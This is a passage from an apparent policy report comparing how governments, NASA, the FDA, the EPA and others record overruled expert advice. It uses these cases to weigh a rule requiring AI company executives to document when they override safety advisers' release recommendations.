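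This is the best experimental evidence that having to write down a reason can change a real decision, but it applies only partly to AI companies. A doctor makes the same decision many times a week, with a guideline that usually gives the right answer, and following it risks little more than disappointing a patient. Release decisions are few, the right answer is in dispute, and waiting may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In the earlier model, G was tiny for the doctors, so a small embarrassment could outweigh it. The blank-field sentence is still worth copying. A company's system could add "The chief executive gave no reason for rejecting this advice" to the file whenever a deadline passed without a reply, and most executives would rather write something than leave that sentence in the file.

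### When the reason becomes a formality

Doctors also have to respond to alerts about dangerous drugs, such as a warning that a new prescription interacts with one the patient already takes. Hospitals and pharmacies have used these alerts for much longer than the antibiotic prompts, with far less encouraging results. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

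Grizzle and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts*, analysed about 292,000 overrides over a year at six medical centres for US veterans. Clinicians had to enter a reason when they overrode a warning about a critical interaction. In 53% of those cases the entry amounted to no reason, and the researchers judged only 20% of the entries useful to a pharmacist checking the order. Common answers were that the patient was already taking the combination or that someone was monitoring the patient.

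Many of these overrides were still good decisions. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts for outpatients. Clinicians overrode a little over half of them, and the study judged about half of the sampled overrides appropriate. Alerts are so frequent, and so often irrelevant, that clinicians learn to dismiss them all in the same way. Requiring clinicians to type in a reason can't fix this, because they have stopped reading the alerts.

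At an AI company, formal safety recommendations are rare enough that a chief executive shouldn't get tired of answering them. But a rule that also covered testers' informal worries could cause that fatigue, because a release manager with forty notes to answer would soon give them all the same stock reply, such as "monitoring in place". That argues for requiring a written reply only when a designated adviser recommends a delay, a restriction or a stop. Having a second person review the replies would also help, because nobody at the medical centres seems to have sent a bad one back.

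A closer equivalent is the rule, in place since the 1990s, that listed British companies must comply with a code of good governance or explain why they don't. The code covers matters such as the independence of directors and having different people as chair and chief executive. Nobody prescribes what an explanation must contain, and shareholders judge whether it is good enough. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy takes roughly the same approach to risk, with the public judging the explanations instead of shareholders.

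*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, so the comply-or-explain system did change behaviour. But companies that didn't comply often gave standard explanations, and the paper also discusses problems with monitoring and enforcement. A company has little reason to write a better explanation if its shareholders don't complain about a standard one.

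Companies also reused stock phrases from one year to the next. A 2012 review by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, reported in FM magazine's *Corporate governance improves slowly in the UK, research shows*, found that of 144 companies that fell short of the code, 72% gave details of why. Seventy-three had fallen short two years running, and two-thirds of those had left their explanation unchanged. Some of the unchanged explanations may still have been true, since a family firm may have the same good reason every year for keeping a founder as chair. But a regulator could not tell from them whether the directors had reconsidered.

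Other companies avoided giving explanations by claiming to comply fully with the code. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, found that an unexpectedly high number of companies in its sample claimed this but couldn't demonstrate it in their reports, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021). An AI company could similarly negotiate with its safety staff until they supported each release, then report that they had supported every one. The council could check companies' claims against their own reports, but outsiders would have no second document to check the AI company's claim against.

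These British results probably carry over to AI better than the medical ones do, because they concern senior people explaining infrequent decisions to an audience with limited time and expertise. They also give a reason not to treat every departure as misconduct. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies which departed from the code for genuine reasons performed better than the rest, including those that complied. A company that never overrides its safety staff might likewise have unusually good executives, unusually timid staff, or executives who accept any advice to avoid having to explain an override.

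### What central bankers said once the transcripts came out

A record of disagreement also affects the people who disagree. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. Staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that transcripts existed going back many years. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish these and all future transcripts with a five-year delay.

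Greenspan had told senators that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members try out half-formed ideas on each other and wouldn't in public. Economists could test his prediction by comparing transcripts from before the change, when members thought they were speaking privately, with transcripts from after it.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members of the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee said about interest rates, and about the likely direction of later changes, before and after 1993. Members became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew that the public would eventually read their words. This fits Meade and Stasavage's initial theory that people who worry about their careers are more reluctant to dissent on the record.

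Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to sort the members' remarks by topic. They compared newer members with experienced ones, reasoning that newer members had more reputation to build and would react more strongly to publicity. When discussing the state of the economy, the newer members covered more topics and referred more to data, as if they had prepared more carefully. When discussing what to do about interest rates, they participated less and strayed less from the agenda. Judging by how much each speaker influenced what others talked about later, the benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity.

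A safety adviser who expects others to read the advice might run better tests and write a more careful memo, but be less willing to recommend a delay. Without that recommendation, the chief executive would have nothing to override. Hansen and colleagues could measure influence on the conversation, but not whether the committee set better interest rates. The balance between more careful work and less willingness to object could easily differ for safety advice.

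Open disagreement may also have dropped because members who know that their words will be published settle their differences beforehand, in phone calls and corridor conversations, and bring an agreed position to the meeting. The transcript would then leave out disagreements that did take place. At an AI company, a private talk between the chief executive and the safety lead could likewise keep a disagreement out of the record.

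Members of the committee became more guarded even though they knew that publication would be delayed by five years. Defenders of disclosure often propose delayed publication as a way to keep debate candid, but here it protected sensitive information without preventing that change. A shorter delay for AI companies, perhaps a year or two, would protect the details of an unfixed weakness until the model was obsolete, but the adviser might still be working for the same chief executive when the document came out.

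Central bankers hold fixed terms and the chairman can't dismiss them, whereas a company can dismiss its safety staff. If even central bankers became more cautious, safety staff might too. However, Greenspan's colleagues were nervous about having every word published. An override record contains a finished recommendation and a reply, and the discussion that led to them can stay private. To encourage candour, a company could record only the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion and the view of any member who asked to be on record as disagreeing, without transcribing the debates.

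### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, has for decades invited staff to dissent in writing. An employee asked to approve a draft document can refuse and attach the reasons (called non-concurrence). An employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a Differing Professional Opinion. A panel that hasn't worked on the matter then reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides in writing, and the employee can appeal.

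Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both routes. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that its equipment could withstand an earthquake on nearby faults. The agency rejected his case in 2014, shortly after the press obtained his confidential filing. He still got an independent panel and a written answer, which is more than the safety lead in the six-week example could count on.

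The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the commission's staff said they would be willing to raise a safety concern through its Differing Professional Opinion programme, and 53% said their co-workers wouldn't use its non-concurrence process. The share who felt unable to report a suspected violation of law for fear of reprisal rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety and chose figures that support its case. The answers about using the two processes also measure what people expect to do, and the 15% figure could partly reflect a preference for talking to a manager first.

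An internal Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), warned that the perception of bad consequences can discourage staff from dissenting, whether or not those consequences occur. Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for years, then wrote a 100-page study of reprisal, which the agency circulated internally in January 2018 (Lochbaum, *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, 2018). According to Utility Dive, the study used surveys from 2013 and 2016 of employees who had used the opinion programme. These employees know best what happens to dissenters, but most had lost an argument with management, which may have affected their answers.

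The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the programmes. It completed a formal assessment in December 2018, and senior managers then considered the recommendations. The commission says it also planned a campaign, open to all staff, that included a panel of employees who had used the programmes. It later revised its rules for differing opinions, partly in response to Pedersen's study, according to the revised directive. That is a respectable reaction, but it also shows that an agency dedicated to safety, with civil-service protection for its staff and decades of practice, was still trying to persuade people to use the programmes.

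AI companies should expect more reluctance, particularly at OpenAI after the dismissals of October 2026. But a safety recommendation is part of an adviser's job, whereas filing a Differing Professional Opinion is an unusual challenge to the institution, which colleagues notice. If the company required a recommendation for every release, including the many where the adviser is content, then writing "wait six weeks" would mean filling in the usual form with a different answer. That would still take some courage, but far less than starting a formal dispute.

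### Records that a court can demand

The legal department may suggest that even an adviser who doesn't fear the chief executive give advice in person rather than in writing. In US civil litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A victim's lawyer would ask for a record of the safety lead requesting more testing and the chief executive refusing among the first documents, and it would be one of the best exhibits if the untested filters had failed.

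Companies have reason to think that a jury would punish them for weighing a danger against the cost of fixing it. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, W. Kip Viscusi (2000) gave hundreds of jury-eligible adults accounts of a company that had sold a product with a known defect. The mock jurors gave the company little credit for having weighed the danger against the cost of a repair. They tended to award more in punitive damages when the company had used a higher value for human life in its calculations, apparently because the larger figure anchored their awards. In the earlier model, such a record would raise L. That might deter the chief executive from overriding the advice, or from letting anyone write it down.

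Google, a leading AI developer, is an example of the second response. In the US government's antitrust case over its search engine, lawyers showed that Google had trained employees to communicate carefully and encouraged them to copy in-house lawyers on sensitive emails, and that its internal chats were deleted after a day by default. In his 2024 ruling, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail, but he didn't impose sanctions. The case had nothing to do with AI safety, but a legal department's habits carry over to other subjects.

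The law limits both tactics. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court confirmed that it covers employees who talk to their company's lawyers. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, or safety advice just because a lawyer received it. In practice, though, someone has to know the document exists and contest the claim of privilege.

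Oral advice is no safer for a company than written advice if the people involved are willing to testify. Mira Murati's account of the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo came out in a deposition, with no document to support it. That left one person's recollection against another's, which is a worse basis for judging either of them than a dated document would have been. Destroying documents becomes risky once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, as OpenAI now must, but a company avoids that risk if it never writes them.

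This makes voluntary override records unattractive, because a company that keeps them takes on legal risk that its competitors avoid. A legal duty to keep them would remove that disadvantage and make not keeping a record a violation instead of a prudent legal precaution. It would also help honest executives, since a record of sensible reasons is useful in their defence.

Another reply is to file the record confidentially. California's SB 53 already exempts some of the reports that AI companies send to the state from public-records requests. That keeps journalists and rivals from reading them, but a plaintiff could still demand the company's own copy. To remove that risk, lawmakers would have to create a privilege, as Congress did for hospitals in 2005. Information that hospitals report to patient safety organisations is now protected from use in most lawsuits. Hospitals can still lose malpractice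 cases because ordinary medical records remain available. An AI law could similarly shield the adviser's analysis but leave the chief executive's decision open to discovery.

A privilege can help companies hide what they knew, and it would weaken the deterrent effect of later discovery. In the model, if confidentiality returned d to 0.4 for a company that also had to notify a body able to stop the release, the chief executive's payoff from releasing would be −0.4, so the chief executive would still wait. If the privilege were so broad that the override could never be discovered, the payoff would be 1 and the release would go ahead. A limited privilege is therefore a reasonable way to get candid advice at a company where someone with the power to intervene reads the advice in time. Without such a reader, confidentiality removes much of the pressure that the record was supposed to create.

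## Overruled advice on record in government, spaceflight and medicine

British ministers, NASA and two US regulators put it in writing when they overrule expert advice, and rules determine who can read the record. These systems have produced decades of recorded overrides, and the consequences of some are now known.

### British ministers who spend against advice

In the UK, the most senior official in a government department is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The accounting officer checks whether every significant plan is lawful and within budget (regularity), meets the standards of public conduct (propriety), offers value for money and is feasible. Under the government's guide *Public spending*, accounting officers should approve such plans in advance, so any objection should come before the money is spent.

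If a plan fails a test, the accounting officer raises the problem with the minister. A minister who still wants to go ahead must give a formal written order, called a ministerial direction. The Institute for Government, a think tank, explains that the official then carries out the plan but the minister bears the responsibility. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the official sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally passes them to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The auditors can investigate and the committee can question everyone involved, but neither can stop the payment.

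Since 2011 the government's default has been to publish directions, according to its *Ministerial Directions* collection. If one has to stay confidential, for example because news of a bailout would alarm a struggling firm's creditors, the official must share it with the chairs of two parliamentary committees. The official also tells them why it is secret and when that reason is expected to end, according to a Treasury answer to a parliamentary question, republished on Parallel Parliament.

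Officials have a selfish reason to ask for a direction. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that the permanent secretary and the minister usually go through "a long period of vigorous argument", and that the direction later protects the official before a committee. In the six-week example, the chief executive's written refusal gives the safety lead no such protection.

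The Institute for Government counted 55 ministerial directions between 1990 and 2015, or about two a year. There were seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. Most of those in 2020 concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, and others let departments exceed their spending limits. Some of these involved little disagreement, since an official can think that an emergency loan scheme is right and still be unable to certify that it is good value.

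The direction over Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children, reflected a real disagreement. In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, asked for a ministerial order before paying the charity £3 million, because he doubted the money would be well spent. Two ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, gave the order. The department paid at the end of July, and the charity closed on 5 August.

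The National Audit Office reported that October that the charity had received at least £46 million of public money over the years. Officials had repeatedly worried about its finances while ministers kept approving grants. Those earlier worries appear to have led to no direction, so the formal record covers only the last of many disagreements. The closure also doesn't prove that Heaton was right, because in 2021 a High Court judge found that the charity would probably have survived but for unfounded allegations of abuse that surfaced just as the money arrived.

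In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, asked for a direction on the plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. Ministers said the scheme would deter people from crossing the English Channel in small boats. Rycroft wrote that he couldn't find enough evidence of a deterrent effect to show that the scheme was good value. Priti Patel, the home secretary, replied that a lack of modelling shouldn't delay the policy, and issued the direction. The government published the letters within days. *Ministerial Directions* (2022), a blog post, noted that journalists then began asking how often ministers issue directions.

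The publicity didn't stop the scheme. The Supreme Court ruled it unlawful in November 2023 because Rwanda was not a safe country for the asylum seekers, a ground unrelated to Rycroft's objection. A new government cancelled it in July 2024. By then the UK had spent about £700 million, according to the new home secretary, and four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily.

In an older case, the objection probably helped undo a decision. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the top official for overseas aid, objected to paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia because he considered it a very bad use of aid money, but ministers ordered him to proceed. Auditors and members of Parliament brought his objection to light more than two years later. A campaign group then sued the government, and in 1994 a court ruled the aid unlawful. By then much of the dam was built, and the government found the rest of the money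 in another budget.

### NASA after the loss of Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and made a hole in the shuttle's wing. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers refused, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*). NASA eventually gave its engineering, safety and medical staff lines of authority separate from those of the projects they check.

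NASA also wrote a procedure for disagreements that can't be settled within a team. Any team member can start it, but only by asking explicitly. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s* excludes milder reactions, such as "I disagree but I can live with it." The dissenter and the decision-maker write a joint memo with the facts they agree on and each side's reasons and recommendation. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. Managers must document their decision, and the dissenter can appeal up to the administrator, who heads the agency.

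NASA's joint memo has an advantage over two separate documents. If the chief executive and the safety lead in the six-week example both had to approve the text, the chief executive couldn't reduce the safety lead's objection to a bland paraphrase. In an extreme case, NASA's safety chief can also suspend an operation that poses an unacceptable risk. Most safety leads at AI companies lack that power, and NASA's dissent procedure leaves it intact.

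It is unclear how often NASA staff use the procedure. In a memo, NASA (2020) renamed it "Formal Dissent" and told each centre to keep a list of dissents, with the status of each and the level it had reached. The agency doesn't appear to publish the lists. Its leaders also rejected a proposal to let the centres settle dissents themselves, because that would have cut off the route to the administrator.

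The best-known recorded dissent at NASA predates the current procedure, which comes from a 2007 revision of the agency's project rules. In June 2006 managers met for two days to decide whether Discovery was ready for mission STS-121, the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. On the first, a large piece of foam had come off the external tank, and engineers had since removed the part it came from. They were now worried about the ice-frost ramps, the foam around the brackets that hold pipes to the tank. They had tried a new design, but it did worse than the old one in a wind tunnel.

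The shuttle programme's manager, Wayne Hale, put the ramps in the highest category of risk, "probable/catastrophic". He explained that he therefore couldn't accept the risk himself and had to refer it to the agency's leaders. The label worked as a trigger, much as a capability threshold is supposed to at an AI company.

Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted "no-go". Both men crossed out the printed sentence on the launch certificate saying that the signatory agreed with proceeding. Harwood (2006) published their handwritten replacements in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*. Scolese's note began, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle". He added that he wouldn't appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the space station. O'Connor also wrote that he was no-go, but ended by agreeing to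 "concur with proceeding with mission".

Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, set the launch for 1 July and explained why at a press conference that afternoon. According to NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), he thought "probable" was the wrong word, since the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and they had caused neither of its two losses. He accepted that the models predicted worse than the flight record showed, and took the mismatch as a sign that NASA didn't understand the problem. He said foam could endanger the shuttle's return but not its ascent, so the crew would reach the station and could wait there for rescue. He admitted he would have had to think harder without that option. He also wanted to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and was willing to risk the programme, but not the crew, to do it.

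This comes close to a complete override record. The advisers wrote their advice by hand, and a named person made the decision, gave his reasons two weeks before the launch, and answered the advisers' actual worry. The two advisers also said publicly that they would have redesigned the ramps first and thought the crew could return safely.

The record is less clear on how many others shared the objection. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran the review, said everyone else on the board had voted to fly. But NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported further dissent, and a forecast by engineers at one centre that the ramps would lose foam four times on this flight. Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch* quoted O'Connor as saying that it was "a real close call", and reported that he said his own office was split. He could have appealed privately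 once more, but only to Griffin, who had already heard the argument.

Discovery launched on 4 July after bad weather and landed safely. Griffin had said that "we are playing the odds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff*, and one safe landing is weak evidence about the odds. Satellite Today's *Shuttle Discovery Launch Doesn’t Resolve All Problems* (2006) reports that he didn't criticise the two dissenters afterwards when a reporter gave him the chance. His restraint may have mattered more than the procedure to staff deciding whether to object to the next launch.

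Such openness didn't last everywhere at NASA. In June 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it took two astronauts to the space station. Managers argued for weeks about whether it could safely bring them home, then sent it back empty. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the investigators' report, which drew on 66 interviews. Some staff felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One said that opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Staff had had the right to file a formal dissent for 17 years, which let them appeal against a decision but couldn't make the meetings before it less hostile.

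The procedure has side effects even where staff feel free to file. Hyde and colleagues, who work at a NASA centre, warn that the threat of a formal dissent can delay a decision. More often, they say, managers accept a risk and staff keep objecting without filing, so the argument continues without a ruling.

### Drug approvals over reviewers' objections

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Its scientists review the evidence, and a more senior official can reject their recommendation. After an approval, the agency publishes much of the file, often including memos from staff who disagreed.

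Sarepta's drug eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys' muscles waste away for lack of the protein dystrophin. Much of the evidence came from a trial of only 12 patients. The FDA's reviewers weren't convinced that the drug worked, and its outside advisers had narrowly voted against it. In July 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, wrote a memo deciding to approve it anyway.

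Both sides accepted that patients on the drug made slightly more dystrophin, but they disagreed about whether that would help. Woodcock thought even a small increase was reasonably likely to bring some benefit. Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, thought patients would need about 10% of the normal level, but the FDA had measured 0.93% in one trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

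Unger filed a formal appeal under the agency's rules for scientific disputes. FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) contains the memo on the appeal that Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, sent to the commissioner, Robert Califf. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, Unger listed five offices that thought Sarepta hadn't shown the drug to be effective. CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* reported that he also feared Woodcock had made up her mind before seeing all the evidence.

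Borio agreed with Unger about the science. Califf could have reversed the decision before any patient bought the drug, but he let it stand. He wrote that overruling the head of a centre was "exceedingly rare", and said that as a political appointee he didn't think he should change her decision. That is a respectable reason, since few people want politicians approving drugs, but it means the one reader who could have stopped the override thought it improper to do so on a scientific question.

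The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016, required another trial, and released documents about its internal dispute over the drug. The dispute apparently led one senior official to resign and another to retire, according to Undark's *FDA Documents Reveal Depths of Internal Rancor Over Drug's Approval Process*. Eight years later, the drug's maker still had no trial result confirming that it helped patients.

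By then the agency was dealing with a second Sarepta treatment for the same disease, a gene therapy called Elevidys. The main trial had missed its primary goal. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, extended the therapy's approval from children aged four and five to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. Senior staff had recommended against this. Marks relied on secondary results, such as how quickly children could get up from the floor. The agency published both his memo and theirs.

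In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after the treatment. The FDA asked Sarepta to suspend shipments that July, and in November it limited the approval to patients who can still walk. The reviewers had mostly questioned whether the therapy worked, so they hadn't predicted these deaths, but if Marks had followed their advice, the FDA would not have approved it for those patients. The memos let outsiders see that he had been told the evidence was weak, but they didn't prevent his decision, and the FDA changed course because of the deaths.

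Nobody seems to count how often senior FDA officials overrule their own staff. More is known about how often the agency rejects the advice of its outside advisers, who vote in public. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from that advice about a fifth of the time, usually because it was stricter than the advisers. So a high rate of overrides wouldn't necessarily mean that leaders were reckless.

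### Air-quality standards and the duty to explain

AI companies have no legal duty to explain why they reject advice. The closest example of such a duty is in the Clean Air Act, which requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on common air pollutants and review them every five years. A seven-member committee of scientists and other experts advises the agency's head. If the agency proposes a limit that differs from the committee's advice "in any important respect", it must publish "an explanation of the reasons for such differences".

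The committee publishes its recommendations, the agency publishes its reply with the proposed rule, and anyone can comment before the rule becomes final. People affected by the final rule can then challenge it in a federal appeals court in Washington. The agency departs from the advice at most a few times a decade, because the process covers only six pollutants and reviews often run late.

In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept its annual limit for fine particles, which damage the lungs and heart, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee had recommended 13 or 14. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency hadn't adequately explained why 15 was enough to protect public health. The court sent the rule back but left the existing limit in force while the agency reconsidered.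 In December 2012 the agency lowered the limit to 12.

In 2008 the agency set the limit for ozone at 0.075 parts per million, although the committee had unanimously recommended between 0.060 and 0.070. This time the same court upheld the health-based limit, in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), partly because of how the advice was worded. The committee hadn't made clear whether it was reporting a scientific finding that people would be harmed at 0.070 or giving its opinion on how much caution was appropriate. The court indicated that the agency's explanation wouldn't have justified rejecting a clear scientific finding, but was enough to justify rejecting a policy preference.

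The six-week example also contains both a finding ("I can't tell you that the filters would stop a skilled attacker") and a preference ("We should be more careful"). The chief executive needs evidence to answer the finding but can reject the preference by having a different one. An adviser who wants a proper answer should write the two separately.

The agency can also avoid explaining a departure from advice by changing its advisers. In 2018, after appointing several new committee members, it disbanded the panel of specialists helping the committee with fine particles. Most of the reshaped committee then supported keeping the existing limit, so in 2020 the agency could keep it without rejecting the majority's advice. The Biden administration dismissed the whole committee in 2021, and the Trump administration did the same in 2025. OpenAI's leadership appoints the company's Safety Advisory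 Group and could change its advisers while attracting less attention.

### Timing, publicity and the power to reverse

| System | When the record exists | Who can read it | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ministerial directions | Before the department spends the money | The auditors and Parliament, and normally the public | The minister, or a court if the spending is unlawful |
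| NASA formal dissent | Ideally before the decision takes effect | Managers up to the administrator; the public only if NASA or staff disclose it | More senior managers |
| FDA disputes | Before approval, if staff appeal in time | Agency leaders at first; the public after approval | The commissioner before approval; the agency can restrict a drug later |
| EPA air-quality limits | With the proposed rule, months before it is final | Everyone | The agency after public comment; a court can send the rule back |

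All four systems can produce a record before the decision takes effect, and the cases at OpenAI mostly lacked such a record. An early record gives others a chance to intervene, but the people who could have done so rarely did. In the Rwanda case, the early readers had no power to stop the spending. Califf could have intervened but declined to, and the final appeal over Discovery would have gone to the man who had made the decision.

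A court is the most independent of these readers and also the slowest. A correction after six years is still worth having for air pollution, which does its damage over decades, but not for an AI model that goes on sale next week. The delay would matter less if a court could suspend the release while it considered the case, but courts are reluctant to do that, and even the 2009 ruling left the disputed limit in place.

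Publicity seems to have explained these disputes more than it settled them, since in each case the decision stood, at least for a while. Because the FDA published both sides' memos, doctors could read why its own staff doubted Elevidys and advise families accordingly. The Rwanda letters gave the scheme's opponents an argument from a government official. The NASA notes showed that a safety chief could vote against a launch and keep his job. Public dissent is also far from standard in US government. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, found that some agencies release almost nothing about the disagreements that staff file.

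### What the counts leave out

When a warning works, there is usually no override to record. If a minister drops a plan because an official threatened to ask for a direction, no direction is issued. The number of recorded overrides therefore can't show how many the system prevented.

The number of directions issued in a year does not show how well the rule deters ministers. Suppose ministers want to push through 10 plans that fail the official tests, and the prospect of a direction makes them drop 40% of those plans. They would issue six directions, the same number as if they had wanted 60 such plans and dropped 90%, though the rule works far better in the second case.

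Some evidence suggests that p is fairly high in Britain. In *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government writes that ministers warned by officials about a policy "will normally decide to pursue other options". Riddell's description of long arguments also fits, since some presumably end with the minister giving way. But these are the impressions of experienced observers. Nobody appears to keep a public list of plans that ministers dropped after an official threatened to ask for a direction, since ministers don't want to advertise bad ideas and officials' advice is confidential.

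The publication rule of 2011 gave ministers more reason to fear embarrassment, but it is hard to tell from the number of directions whether it deterred them. There were about 50 directions in the two decades before the 2010 election, or two to three a year, and only five between that election and February 2015. The coalition government of those years was also cutting spending, however, so it may have proposed fewer expensive schemes. The count then rose sharply under the same rule, first as departments prepared for Brexit and then because of the pandemic. Changes in how many schemes officials had reason to object to probably explain most of these swings.

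The published list of directions isn't complete either. When a member of Parliament asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it doesn't publish that information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

The overrides that remain on record are also a biased sample. Ministers presumably drop the plans they care about least, so directions will tend to concern unusually important or political plans. The outcomes of those plans don't show how reliable officials' warnings are in general, because nobody can know whether the dropped plans would have gone better or worse.

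Calculating how often leaders override advice requires a record of all the advice, including what they followed. Zhang and colleagues could do this for the FDA because its outside advisers vote in public whether or not the agency follows them. The same is possible for the EPA's committee, but not for British officials, whose warnings stay private when they are heeded. An AI company that logged every formal safety recommendation, and what its leaders did about it, would let later readers calculate its override rate.

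Such a log would still miss advice that staff softened or never gave, which the Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest might happen. It also wouldn't prove that the record caused leaders to accept the advice, since some would have accepted it anyway. Measuring the record's effect would require comparing similar companies or departments with and without the rule, or the same ones before and after it started, while little else changed. Neither comparison is easy with only a handful of frontier developers.

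### How an AI company differs

Comparing the FDA cases with decisions at an AI company can be misleading. Woodcock and Marks were regulators deciding on Sarepta's drug, and neither stood to profit from its sales. A chief executive who releases a model over the safety lead's objection is both applicant and regulator, as if Sarepta had overruled its own scientists and then approved its own drug.

NASA is the closest match to an AI company, because it flies its own missions and has schedules to keep. Michael Griffin, its administrator, wanted to finish the space station, and this coloured his judgment, as he more or less said. But he had no financial stake in the shuttle. He also answered to Congress and faced questions from reporters who had followed the programme for years and knew what to ask.

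Public bodies also apply tests written by others. A British minister can ignore the Treasury's value-for-money test but can't rewrite it, and the EPA can't amend the Clean Air Act. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own safety frameworks, so an executive who dislikes a rule can have it changed instead of overriding it, which Patel and Griffin could not do.

The advisers' positions also differ. A permanent secretary has a personal duty to object, and Parliament will want to know why if the official stays silent. Most of the NASA and FDA staff in these cases were career civil servants, whom a leader can't easily dismiss for giving unwelcome advice, though POGO warns that US whistleblower law doesn't always protect staff who merely disagree with a policy. By contrast, a safety lead at an AI company typically depends on the chief executive for the job and often holds shares whose value depends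 on the next launch.

Finally, public bodies have outside reviewers whom they didn't choose and can't dismiss. The National Audit Office can demand a department's papers, and a court can order the EPA to reconsider a decision. An AI company's outside evaluators work under terms the company agreed to, and current disclosure laws mostly cover models and incidents. A company could introduce written directions next week, using a form modeled on NASA's joint memo and signed by the chief executive, but creating an auditor with a right to see them would take legislation.
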